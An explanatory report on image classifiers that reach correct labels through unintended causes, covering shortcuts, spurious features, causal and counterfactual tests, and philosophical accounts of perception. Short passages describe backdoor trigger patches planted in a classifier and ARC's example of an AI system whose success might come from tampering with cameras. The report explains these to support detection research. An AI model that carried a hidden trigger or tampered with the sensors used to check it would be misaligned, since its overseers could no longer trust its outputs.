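# Right-looking labels with the wrong cause in image classifiers

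## How an image classifier turns pixels into a label

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dumbbell", "banana" or "desk". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are set by training on pictures that people have labelled. They are usually right on ordinary photographs, but they can give the right label because of something other than the object it names, such as something that tends to appear beside the object or a pattern too faint for anyone to see.

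### Pixels, scores and confidence

The network receives a picture as numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. In Maji's (2026) computer vision course, each number is between 0 and 1. The simplest classifier in that course multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It does this for each of ten classes with different weights, so it needs 30,720 weights and ten constants to produce ten scores. The raw score for a class is called its logit.

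Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the example of a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The largest logit always gets the largest probability, so the label is "chicken", and the classifier's confidence in it is 0.69.

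Only the differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities where they were. With just two classes a single difference remains, call it s, and the softmax shrinks to

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

The classifier's probabilities sum to 1 for any picture, so a photograph of something not on its list of labels still gets one of those labels.

### Layers and features

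Scoring pixels directly works badly on photographs, because the same dumbbell covers different pixels in every picture. Deep networks therefore put layers between the pixels and the logits. Each layer is made of units, or neurons, that compute a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. In a common design, a neuron outputs zero whenever that sum is negative. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), gave 10 to 30 layers as typical for the time. It described a progression from edges and corners in the first layer, through parts such as a door or a leaf, to entire buildings or trees in the last few.

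In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced some of these steps weight by weight through InceptionV1, a network that Google trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each takes its input from earlier neurons that respond to simpler curves and lines, and the strong positive weights lie along the arc of the curve. Deeper in the network, a neuron that responds to cars has positive weights for car windows at the top of the image area it covers and for wheels at the bottom. The network has two pathways for dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways suppress each other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way.

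A feature here is a pattern in the image, or the network's internal response to it, that raises or lowers the score of a class. A single neuron can respond to several features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so its output alone doesn't show which of them was in the picture. Olah and colleagues therefore define features as directions. If a layer has 500 neurons, its response to a picture is a list of 500 numbers, which is a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A direction in that space gives each number a weight, and the strength of the feature is the weighted sum. A logit is also a weighted sum, computed on the last layer's response, so a feature raises the logit of "dumbbell" more when its direction is closer to the weights for "dumbbell". For earlier layers the relation is less direct. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*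 (2019) used a linear approximation to estimate which class a given internal response supports.

The idea that each concept has its own direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) cites evidence for it from steering (pushing a layer's response along a direction) and from linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's response, which researchers fit separately from the network to predict some property of the picture. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes on the vision model DINOv3 accounted for 88% of the variance in the positions of things in a scene. Probes on the same architecture with random, untrained weights still reached 66% once their penalty was better tuned. A probe that works is therefore weak evidence that training created the direction, and even weaker evidence that any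 label depends on it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) also raises some doubt about the geometry. Its study of an earlier model, DINOv2, began from the linear hypothesis but ended by proposing that a concept is closeness to a landmark in the space, not a single direction.

### What the labels leave open

Training starts from random weights. A program computes the probabilities for a labelled picture, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. For the chicken picture above, it is 0.37 if the label is "chicken" and 2.30 if the label is "dog". The correction to each logit depends on the probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the label is "chicken", the differences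 are 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so the adjustment raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two.

The loss keeps falling after the label is right. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, if a linear classifier sorts all its training pictures correctly, multiplying all its weights by ever larger numbers drives the loss towards zero and the confidences towards 0 and 1 without changing any labels. So high confidence may partly reflect how long the training ran.

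Nothing in this procedure marks the part of the picture that the label refers to. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with a network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. A network could solve this task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. New test pictures made in the same way therefore cannot be used to determine which rule the network learned. When the experimenters put stars and moons in new places, the network's performance dropped to guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

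People would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured either shape or location. The network relied on location at least partly because of its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, could not have done so.

More data of the same kind does not help. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that, in general, when features are correlated, importance can shift from one to another without changing the model's quality. Of the 77 public datasets it surveyed, 92% contained a pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, and 68% had an unstable ranking of features by importance. Features with a correlation of 0.5 are far from always occurring together, so most of those datasets contain some cases that could be used to tell the features apart. In the dumbbell example,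 there may have been no such cases.

### The dumbbell and the arm

To check what their networks had learned, Mordvintsev and his colleagues at Google started with an image of random noise and changed it little by little to raise the score of a chosen class. They kept neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in natural photographs. For "dumbbell", this produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network had "never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it", but gave no count of training photographs with and without arms.

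Olah and colleagues argue that such pictures establish a causal link, because the process that generates them adds things only to strengthen the network's response. By that argument, the arms did raise the dumbbell score in Google's network, though the requirement that the pictures have natural-looking statistics also affects what appears in them. The pictures don't show how much the arms contributed, or whether the network would have labeled an arm with an empty hand a dumbbell.

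A toy classifier makes those possibilities concrete. Suppose the earlier layers have reduced every picture to two features. Let m be 1 if the picture contains metal with knobs on the ends and 0 if not, and let a be 1 if it contains a flexed arm and 0 if not. There are two classes, "dumbbell" and "not dumbbell", and the difference between their logits is

s = 3m + 3a − 2.

A weightlifter holding a dumbbell gives s = 4 and a confidence of 0.98 in "dumbbell". An empty beach gives s = −2 and a confidence of 0.12. A dumbbell lying on the floor and a bare flexed arm both give s = 1 and a confidence of 0.73, although people intend the label to mean the metal, and the arm is only part of what usually produces the label. Adding m and a removes the difference between these two images, which a classifier would preserve if it reported m and a separately.

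Now suppose that every training picture contained either both features or neither. Other rules would then have fitted the labels just as well:

| Picture | 3m + 3a − 2 | 6m − 2 | 6a − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal and arm | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Metal alone | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Arm alone | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Training tests the rules only on the first two rows, where they give identical results. Any two weights that add up to 6 would give the same results on those rows, even 9 for the metal and −3 for the arm, which would count an arm as evidence against a dumbbell.

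An even split is a natural outcome of how training corrects the weights. The correction to a weight is the error on the picture multiplied by the value of the feature. Because m and a are equal in every training picture, their weights receive equal corrections at every step. Training therefore changes the sum of the two weights but not their difference, which stays at its random starting value, so weights that start equal remain equal. In a deep network, the features also change during training, and one may be easier to learn than the other, so the split may be uneven even though the labels still favor neither feature.

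In newer models, recognition of dumbbells also depends on accompanying objects, though not the same ones. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, and searched for the accompanying object that most affected whether each model recognised the main one. For dumbbells, these objects were kettlebells, yoga blocks, a fitness tracker and floor tiles, depending on the model, and the difference in recognition ranged from 6 to 12.7 percentage points. GPT-4 proposed the candidate objects, so arms may be missing from the results only because they were not tested.

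In 2020, AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong used Google's dumbbell example to distinguish two failures that are easy to confuse. In one, a classifier passes its tests but responds to something other than what people intended, such as the arm in the dumbbell example. In the other, carefully chosen noise that people hardly notice makes the classifier mislabel an image, such as labeling a panda "gibbon".

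### Unusual images and interventions

The change to the panda is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image computed to alter the label while people still see the same thing. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the score and adjust many pixels slightly at once. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still describes defending against this as a challenge.

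An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that the training data did not contain. An example for the network of Geirhos and colleagues was an image of a star in a corner where the training images had shown only moons. For the toy classifier, a picture of a bare arm is out-of-distribution if its training pictures never showed an arm without a dumbbell.

To find out which feature produced a label, researchers use interventions, in which they change one thing, keep everything else fixed and compute the output again. An intervention on an image changes part of the picture. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) added random noise to the regions that particular features of a standard network respond to, and measured how far accuracy on the class fell. Accuracy fell by 46 percentage points for one feature of the class "wok" and by 8 for one feature of "desk". The noise hides what was there but also makes the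 picture unlike the training photographs, which may account for some of the drop.

To intervene on a layer, a researcher runs the unchanged picture through the network up to that layer, overwrites the strength of one feature there, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. Researchers can also edit the weights. Olah and colleagues built an artificial curve detector by setting all its weights by hand, based on their account of how the original detector worked, and it behaved much like the original.

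In the toy classifier, an intervention on a layer could mean setting a to 0. The confidence for the dumbbell on the floor stays at 0.73, because a was already 0. The confidence for the bare arm falls from 0.73 to 0.12.

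## What it means for a label to have the wrong cause

### Intended causes and usual causes

When people say that a classifier gave a label for the wrong reason, they may mean that the label came from something other than the object it names, or that the classifier reached the label differently from how it does on ordinary pictures. Google's dumbbell pictures show that the first can be true without the second. If nearly every dumbbell in the training photographs had an arm attached, an arm is an ordinary source of the label "dumbbell", even though arms are not part of what the word means.

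The intended cause of a label is the thing in the image that people mean by it. The usual cause is whatever produces the label on ordinary training images, whether anyone intended it or not. Crossing the two gives four cases:

| | Usual | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A familiar kind of dumbbell, recognised as such | A genuine dumbbell of a new design |
| Not intended | An arm, which usually comes with dumbbells | A planted patch, or noise computed to raise the dumbbell score |

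Researchers have several names for what appears in the bottom row, including shortcuts, spurious features, non-robust features and triggers. This report calls all of these misattributed features, meaning features that the classifier uses as evidence for a class even though they are not part of what the class name refers to.

Whether a label is correct is a separate question from what caused it. In the top row, the thing named is in the picture, so the label is right. In the bottom row, the label can be right or wrong, since an arm may or may not be holding a dumbbell. Suppose someone has tampered with a classifier so that it answers "airplane" whenever a small patch, called a trigger, appears in the image. The label is wrong if the patch is on a picture of a truck, but right if it is on a picture of an airplane, and a test that counts correct answers records the airplane case as a success.

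The new dumbbell design illustrates that an unusual cause can be a good one. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, gives an example with higher stakes. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and none of its training examples contains a robbery. If it stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that never came up in training. A check that tests only whether the diamond is safe "for the normal reason" may flag this defence as readily as it flags tampering with the cameras. An unusual picture also doesn't imply an unusual cause, because a classifier may recognise a dumbbell on the Moon in the same way it recognises one in a gym.

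Whether a cause is usual also depends on how finely one divides the causes. ARC imagines a behaviour with a billion equally important causes. Each accounts for a billionth of the cases, so anyone who treats causes that rare as suspect will suspect all of them.

### Changing the object and changing the rest

A landbird photographed in front of water is still a landbird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why a bird classifier should rely on the bird and ignore the background. The same reasoning gives a counterfactual test for any label: it should change if the object changes and stay the same if anything else does.

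In the picture of a weightlifter holding a dumbbell, the metal m and the arm a are both 1, and the toy classifier gives the label "dumbbell" whenever s is above zero. The rule s = 6m − 2 passes the test because removing the metal lowers s from 4 to −2, while removing the arm leaves it at 4. The rule s = 6a − 2 fails both parts of the test because the label stays the same when the metal is removed and changes when the arm is removed. The rule s = 9m − 3a − 2 also passes. Removing the arm raises s from 4 to 7 but doesn't change the label, so only the score shows that the arm counted against "dumbbell".

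The kind of change the test allows matters a great deal. Classifier decisions are often explained by finding a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that such counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples. A search over pixels for the smallest change that stops a picture from being labeled "panda" will tend to find faint noise that leaves the panda in place. They propose restoring the meaning of the counterfactual statement. For this test, that suggests changing things in the scene, such as replacing the dumbbell with a rolling pin or the arm with a table, and then checking how the classifier labels the new picture.

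In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, the philosopher David Lewis (1980) proposed a similar condition for human sight, to separate seeing from a hallucination that happens to match the scene. In one of his examples, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the visual experience of a certain landscape. A light meter on his head turns them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough. By chance, he is facing just such a landscape in bright light. The scene causes his experience and the experience matches the scene, yet he does not see. The patch on the real airplane is much like the light meter. It is part of the picture and it caused a true label, but it would have caused the same label on a picture of a truck.

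Lewis argues that a process can count as sight even if it is unusual or rarely succeeds, so the light meter case cannot be ruled out just for being unusual. A camera wired to the brain could give a blind person real sight by a process that no natural eye uses. An artificial eye with a loose wire lets its owner see whenever the wire touches its contact, even if that happens only once. Frequent success is also not enough, because a lucky run of hallucinations could go on for years without becoming sight.

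Lewis requires that the experience would still have matched the scene if the scene had been different. There must be a large class of alternative scenes, divided into many subclasses. Any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences. He adds that this is a matter of degree, depending on how large the class is, how many subclasses it has, and how closely the experiences match the scenes.

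A classifier with two labels can distinguish only two subclasses, which is poor sight by Lewis's standard, but his condition still helps us think about the arm. Among pictures that contain either both metal and an arm or neither, the rule s = 6a − 2 always gives the correct label and meets the condition as well as a two-label classifier can. The rule fails when the class also includes bare arms and dumbbells lying on the floor. The verdict on the arm therefore depends on which alternative pictures one counts, and Lewis gives no rule for how large the class must be. The patch is a clearer case, because once it is in the picture, no change to the rest of the scene affects the label.

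### When either feature would have been enough

The rule s = 3m + 3a − 2 is a harder case for the test. With metal and arm both present, s is 4. Removing either one leaves s at 1, and the label is still "dumbbell". In law and philosophy, a but-for cause is something without which the result would not have happened, so neither the metal nor the arm is a but-for cause of the label. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The stock example is a fire started by two arsonists when one match would have been enough. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) counts each arsonist as an actual cause of the fire, although neither is a but-for cause.

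"Actual cause" is a term from the work of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a version of the definition in which a cause can be a set of things. Changing the whole set must change the result, possibly with some other things held at their actual values, and changing only part of the set must not be enough. For the weightlifter, the cause is the metal and the arm together. Each member of a cause has a degree of responsibility of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest cause it belongs to, so the metal and the arm each get 1/2. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) uses the formula 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other features that have to change before this one becomes decisive, which also gives 1/2 here.

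Another approach is to divide the score between the features. The score s rises by 6 from the empty beach to the weightlifter, and the metal and the arm contribute 3 each. The confidence doesn't divide as neatly, because each feature's share depends on the order in which the features are added. The first feature added raises the confidence from 0.12 to 0.73, and the second raises it from 0.73 to 0.98. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a share of 0.43.

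Responsibility and share of the score agree here only because the weights are equal. Under the rule s = 4.5m + 1.5a − 2, the weightlifter still scores 4, but removing the metal now gives −0.5 and changes the label. The metal has a responsibility of 1 and the arm has 0, although the arm supplied a quarter of the rise in the score. Responsibility describes how the label could have been different. The share of the score is the better guide to whether a classifier uses an arm as evidence at all, since it does not drop to zero when another feature is strong enough alone.

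Classifiers often have more than one sufficient cause for a label in the same picture. Chockler and colleagues searched for small parts of an image that kept the original label when a plain colour covered everything else. In a photograph of a tennis player that the network ResNet50 labelled "racket", they found two such parts that overlapped the racket and a third that was a piece of the player's shorts. The network's confidence was 0.25 for the shorts and about 0.23 for each piece of racket. Of 3,923 ImageNet pictures, 3,590 had at least two sufficient parts that did not overlap. When the search accepted only parts that kept at least 90% of the original confidence, the number fell to 1,871, just under half of all the pictures.

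Most of these cases need not involve a misattributed feature. A peacock's head and tail can each be enough for the label "peacock", and both are part of the bird. A small patch of shorts on a blank background is a strange picture, and 0.25 is a low confidence, so we can't infer from the result how much the shorts contributed in the full photograph. *CLEAR Image*, the method in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021), avoids the blank background by swapping in segments from a contrasting image. Still, the numbers suggest that anyone who removes one part of an image at a time will often see no change in the label, and could wrongly conclude that the part had no effect.

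### Causes held in reserve

The label is also overdetermined when a real airplane has a patch on it. A tampered classifier would normally recognise the airplane without the patch, and the patch would be enough to produce the label if the airplane weren't there. It is therefore unclear what it means to say that the label came from the patch.

Suppose w is 1 if the picture contains an airplane and p is 1 if it contains the patch. Inside the network, a response r detects airplanes, but the patch switches it off, so r = w(1 − p). The score is s = 6r + 6p − 2. When both are present, r is 0, and the whole rise in the score comes from the patch. In a second network, the patch raises the score only when there is no airplane. This network has an internal response q = p(1 − w), and its score is s = 6w + 6q − 2. When both are present, q is 0, and the whole rise comes from the airplane.

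Both networks score a picture −2 if it contains neither an airplane nor the patch, and 4 otherwise, so no change to the image can distinguish them. If one considers only pictures and outputs, as Chockler and colleagues do, the airplane and the patch each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in both networks. Intervening on a layer reveals the difference. In the first network, holding r at 0 and removing the patch lowers s to −2. In the second, holding q at 0 and removing the airplane does the same. When r and q are included among the variables, the patch meets the definition of an actual cause in the first network, and the airplane meets it in the second. Similarly, when two children throw rocks at a bottle, the definition identifies the rock that hit as the cause, even though the other would have broken the bottle a moment later.

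Lewis discussed a case like the second network. A man's eyes work normally, but a censor stands ready to give him the same experience if the scene changes. The scene happens to be the right one, so the censor does nothing. Lewis thought that the man does not see, because he cannot tell one scene from another. Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replied that this is a clear case of seeing. The experience depends on an intermediate stage in the man's visual system, and that stage depends on the scene, even though the experience would be the same if the scene changed. Both views are useful for understanding a classifier. Le Catt's stepwise dependence concerns how this label was caused, while Lewis's condition concerns whether the classifier can tell patched pictures with airplanes from patched pictures without them, which neither network can do.

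### Four lines that form a square

ARC describes a small experiment that would be a good test of methods for telling causes apart. A program turns a string of 10,000 bits into an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Different bits make it draw lines, squares or circles, or turn single pixels on or off. A detector trained on these images responds when there is a square near the centre. Usually it responds because the program drew a square there, but in a crowded enough image it may also respond because four separate lines happen to be in roughly the right places. The aim is to tell these cases apart automatically, using the internal responses of both the program and the detector.

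The four lines are clearly an unusual cause, but whether they are a wrong one depends on what "square" means. If it means a shape with four equal sides and four right angles, then four lines that meet at the corners are a square, however they got there. They also pass the counterfactual test, since moving one of the lines breaks the shape and the label should then disappear. But if "square" means that the program carried out an instruction to draw a square, the lines only look like one, and the label was a lucky guess about the bits.

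If the lines match a drawn square pixel for pixel, the detector's own responses will be identical in the two cases. The cases differ only in how the program made the image, which is why ARC's task includes that program's internal responses. Similarly, a hollow plastic dumbbell from a film set may look exactly like a steel one in a photograph, and then nothing computed from the picture can distinguish them. If the lines only roughly form a square, with gaps at the corners, people may disagree about whether the image contains a square. The example therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table, and its row depends on what the person who trained the detector wanted it to find.

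### Buckner's case for artefacts

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner questioned whether the noise that turns a "panda" into a "gibbon" clearly belongs in the bottom row. Experiments had suggested that some of the patterns behind adversarial perturbations also help to predict the right labels on ordinary photographs. Researchers disagreed about whether these were real patterns in the data or accumulated noise. Buckner proposed a third possibility, that at least some are artefacts, which are systematic and reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world.

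The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. Someone who knows about the Doppler effect can use the shift to work out the train's speed, but a naive listener may wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed. Buckner's more technical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. If one builds a sudden step out of smooth waves, their sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot helps locate the jump but misrepresents the signal's height. In a heartbeat recording, it might help someone find the phases of the beat, but it could cause serious mistakes if they were using the signal's voltage to set a pacemaker.

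If some adversarial patterns are like this, discarding them all would waste information, and relying on them without knowing their origin would be dangerous. Buckner recommends sorting them into kinds and identifying which network designs produce each kind. He also suggests training many different networks on the same data, because a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be a product of one design. He concedes that "artefact" is hard to define. If it means an undesirable product of processing, the same pattern can be an artefact for one purpose and not for another.

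In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others and carry no pattern that another network can learn from. These examples limit Buckner's argument but don't refute it, because he claimed only that some of the patterns in adversarial examples are artefacts.

HLRS's blog post *The strangest error* raises a philosophical objection. It argues that a theory of artefacts would have to predict them without running the network, which would require a general justification for preferring some patterns over others when drawing conclusions from data. Finding that justification is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman invented the colour "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain time or blue after it, and asked why green emeralds should support "all emeralds are green" and not "all emeralds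 are grue". The post argues that if the riddle has no solution, there can be no theory of artefacts. That seems too strong, because particular kinds of artefact can be explained even if a theory of every artefact may be out of reach. Buckner mentions the checkerboard patterns that early image generators left in their pictures. Researchers traced these to a particular operation in the networks and found ways to reduce them without solving Goodman's riddle.

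One can also accept that a pattern is an artefact and still call the label an error. Rathkopf and Heinrichs, in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (2023), define a "strange error" as one that results from a change people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and that would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. They imagine a medical system that reports meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of some inscrutable pattern in the scan. The pattern may be useful on average, but the diagnosis is still wrong for this patient. They would welcome the kind of theory Buckner wants, because it might help people anticipate such mistakes.

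Buckner (2021) argued that some of the verdicts may not be mistakes. Zhou and Firestone had shown people meaningless images that fool classifiers, and found that people could often guess which label from a list the classifier had chosen. A person can say that an inkblot looks like a duck without thinking it is one, but a classifier that has to choose a label from its list can't express that difference. This is a fair defence of those labels if they report resemblance. It is a weaker defence of labelling the panda a gibbon, because the panda doesn't look like a gibbon to anyone. People who use a classifier also generally want to know what is in the picture.

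### Who decides what was intended

Studying the network and its training pictures can reveal the usual cause of a label, but the intended cause has to come from people, who seldom spell it out. In Steinmann and colleagues' formal definition, a correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. The definition takes the list of relevant features as given. They accept that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious.

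Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed 287 papers to see how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, but only 12 of the papers used a causal definition. In 44% of the papers, researchers objected that the correlation would not hold on new data, and in 36% they objected that the feature was irrelevant to the task. Papers also appealed to harm (28%) and to what a human would do (18%), and some gave more than one reason.

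These standards can disagree about the arm. The arm is irrelevant, since it is not part of a dumbbell, but relying on it may generalise quite well as long as people keep photographing dumbbells in use. A person who saw a blurred object in a weightlifter's fist might well use the arm as a clue, and it is hard to see whom a classifier would harm by doing the same. Researchers who appeal to new data also rarely say which data they mean, and Bell and Wang note that no correlation would hold on every possible set of pictures.

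The list of labels also shapes what a classifier is intended to recognize in a picture. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and one of its pictures shows a person posing with their catch. The list includes "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts in this dataset. Bell and Wang point out that the photographer might have said the picture was of the person.

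The counterfactual test requires someone to say, for a reasonable range of changes to an image, which ones should alter the label. It doesn't require an exact account of what "dumbbell" should respond to, which is probably impossible to write. Almost everyone would agree that adding a sticker in the corner shouldn't change the label and that replacing the dumbbell with a rolling pin should. People are less likely to agree about a drawing of a dumbbell, a dumbbell-shaped cake, or a bar with the weights taken off. Whoever commissions the classifier has to decide those cases, and two buyers of the same classifier could reasonably decide differently.

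## Features that usually accompany the object

Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can get most pictures of cows right by responding to the grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and could label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". Grass is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the class in the training data but is not the object. It often causes the label, though this is unintended, as with the arms in Google's dumbbell pictures.

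### Why training picks up shortcuts

Many things in a photograph can predict its label, including the object and any shortcuts. Which of them a network learns depends partly on how easy each one is to learn. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), Bender, Delzer and colleagues trained networks on pictures of a square against a plain background. The label depended only on the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background usually matched it, and the networks relied on the background. Bender and colleagues attribute this to the correlation combined with the larger number of pixels in the background.

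To see why the number of pixels matters, suppose a linear classifier takes the pixel values as input, 1 for bright and −1 for dark, and all its weights start at zero. As long as the square and the background match, every weight grows at the same rate, like the weights for the metal and the arm in the toy classifier. If the square has 100 pixels and the background has 900, the background supplies nine tenths of the score and decides the label whenever the two don't match.

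Suppose the background and the square indicate different labels in 5% of the training pictures. The classifier gets those pictures wrong at first, and each error shifts some weight from the background to the square. But such pictures are rare, and a deep network can memorise them instead, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. That removes the errors without making the network any better at judging squares. Delzer and Bender also describe a general tendency of deep networks to rely on simple features, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks, rather than more complex ones that bear on the task.

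As with the stars and moons, test pictures of the same kind don't expose the shortcut. About 5% of them are exceptions too, so a classifier that uses only the background scores 95% while getting every exception wrong. Something similar happens on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object usually match the type of car. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) reports that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.7% on it, but only 47.7% on the group of pictures the networks handled worst.

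Researchers have run into the same problem in animal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. More trials in the same maze would only have reinforced the mistake. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

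### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts strong enough to produce a label without the object. It used a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Altering a picture to raise such a network's score for a class produces changes people can recognise, whereas with an ordinary network it would mostly produce noise.

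Neuhaus and colleagues split a class's logit, which is made up of weighted responses from 2,048 neurons, into parts. They used principal component analysis to find the combinations of responses that varied the most across the training pictures of that class. One part of the "hummingbird" logit was high for pictures with a bird feeder.

The researchers tested what each part responded to by starting from a plain grey image and changing it to increase the part's value. They did this for the 128 parts that varied most in each class, and kept the ten whose images got the highest confidence. A person then looked at each image, together with heat maps and the five training pictures in which the part's value was highest, and marked the part if it mainly responded to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 230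 classes remained, including graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus for "koala" and jets of water for "fireboat". A feature could make the list even if most of the training pictures didn't show it. The bird feeder, for example, was visible in only 15% of the hummingbird pictures, and partly visible in another 15%.

The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the accompanying feature without the object. They sorted nine million pictures from another collection by how strongly they activated each part, added some from the photo site Flickr, and found many that four different networks all labeled as the missing object. In ten examples with a feeder and no hummingbird, the confidence in "hummingbird" ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

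The networks labeled the bird feeder pictures "hummingbird", including two that showed bees on the feeder. ImageNet has no label for a bird feeder, so "hummingbird" could be the nearest option for the other pictures. But ImageNet does have a "bee" label, so a missing label doesn't explain the errors on the two bee pictures.

Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet from such photographs, with 75 pictures for each of 100 features. They score a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability for the class to a random picture with the object than to a random picture with only the companion. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing gives 0.5. At least two of the four networks had already mislabeled each picture in the set, so the scores are useful for comparing classifiers but don't measure how often a classifier mislabels bird feeders in general.

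The network used for the search scored 0.63 on average. Several stronger networks trained only on the standard 1,000 classes scored between 0.80 and 0.88. Others, first trained on a larger version of ImageNet that has classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, scored between 0.89 and 0.92. Having a label for the accompanying feature seems to help, but it doesn't remove the problem.

Neuhaus and colleagues also deleted the marked parts from the logit whenever they raised it. This increased the search network's score from 0.63 to 0.76 but lowered its accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 57.4% to 56.8%. They think some of the lost accuracy came from pictures that the network could label correctly only from the surroundings, because cropping often removes the object from the test pictures for "puck" and "balance beam".

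### The hospital in the X-ray

An older study shows how much of a good test result can come from a shortcut. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. According to the records, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

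Researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. On new X-rays from the same two places, its AUC was 0.931, meaning that a random X-ray with pneumonia had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a random one without. On X-rays from Indiana, the AUC was 0.815. But when they tested the network on Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays separately, the AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

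The combined figure is higher because pneumonia is more common among the Mount Sinai patients than among the NIH patients. Going by the overall rates, if you pair each patient with pneumonia in the joint test set with each patient without it, in about 73% of pairs the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH. A classifier can rank all those pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital, without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

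A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

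None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from either hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
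| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
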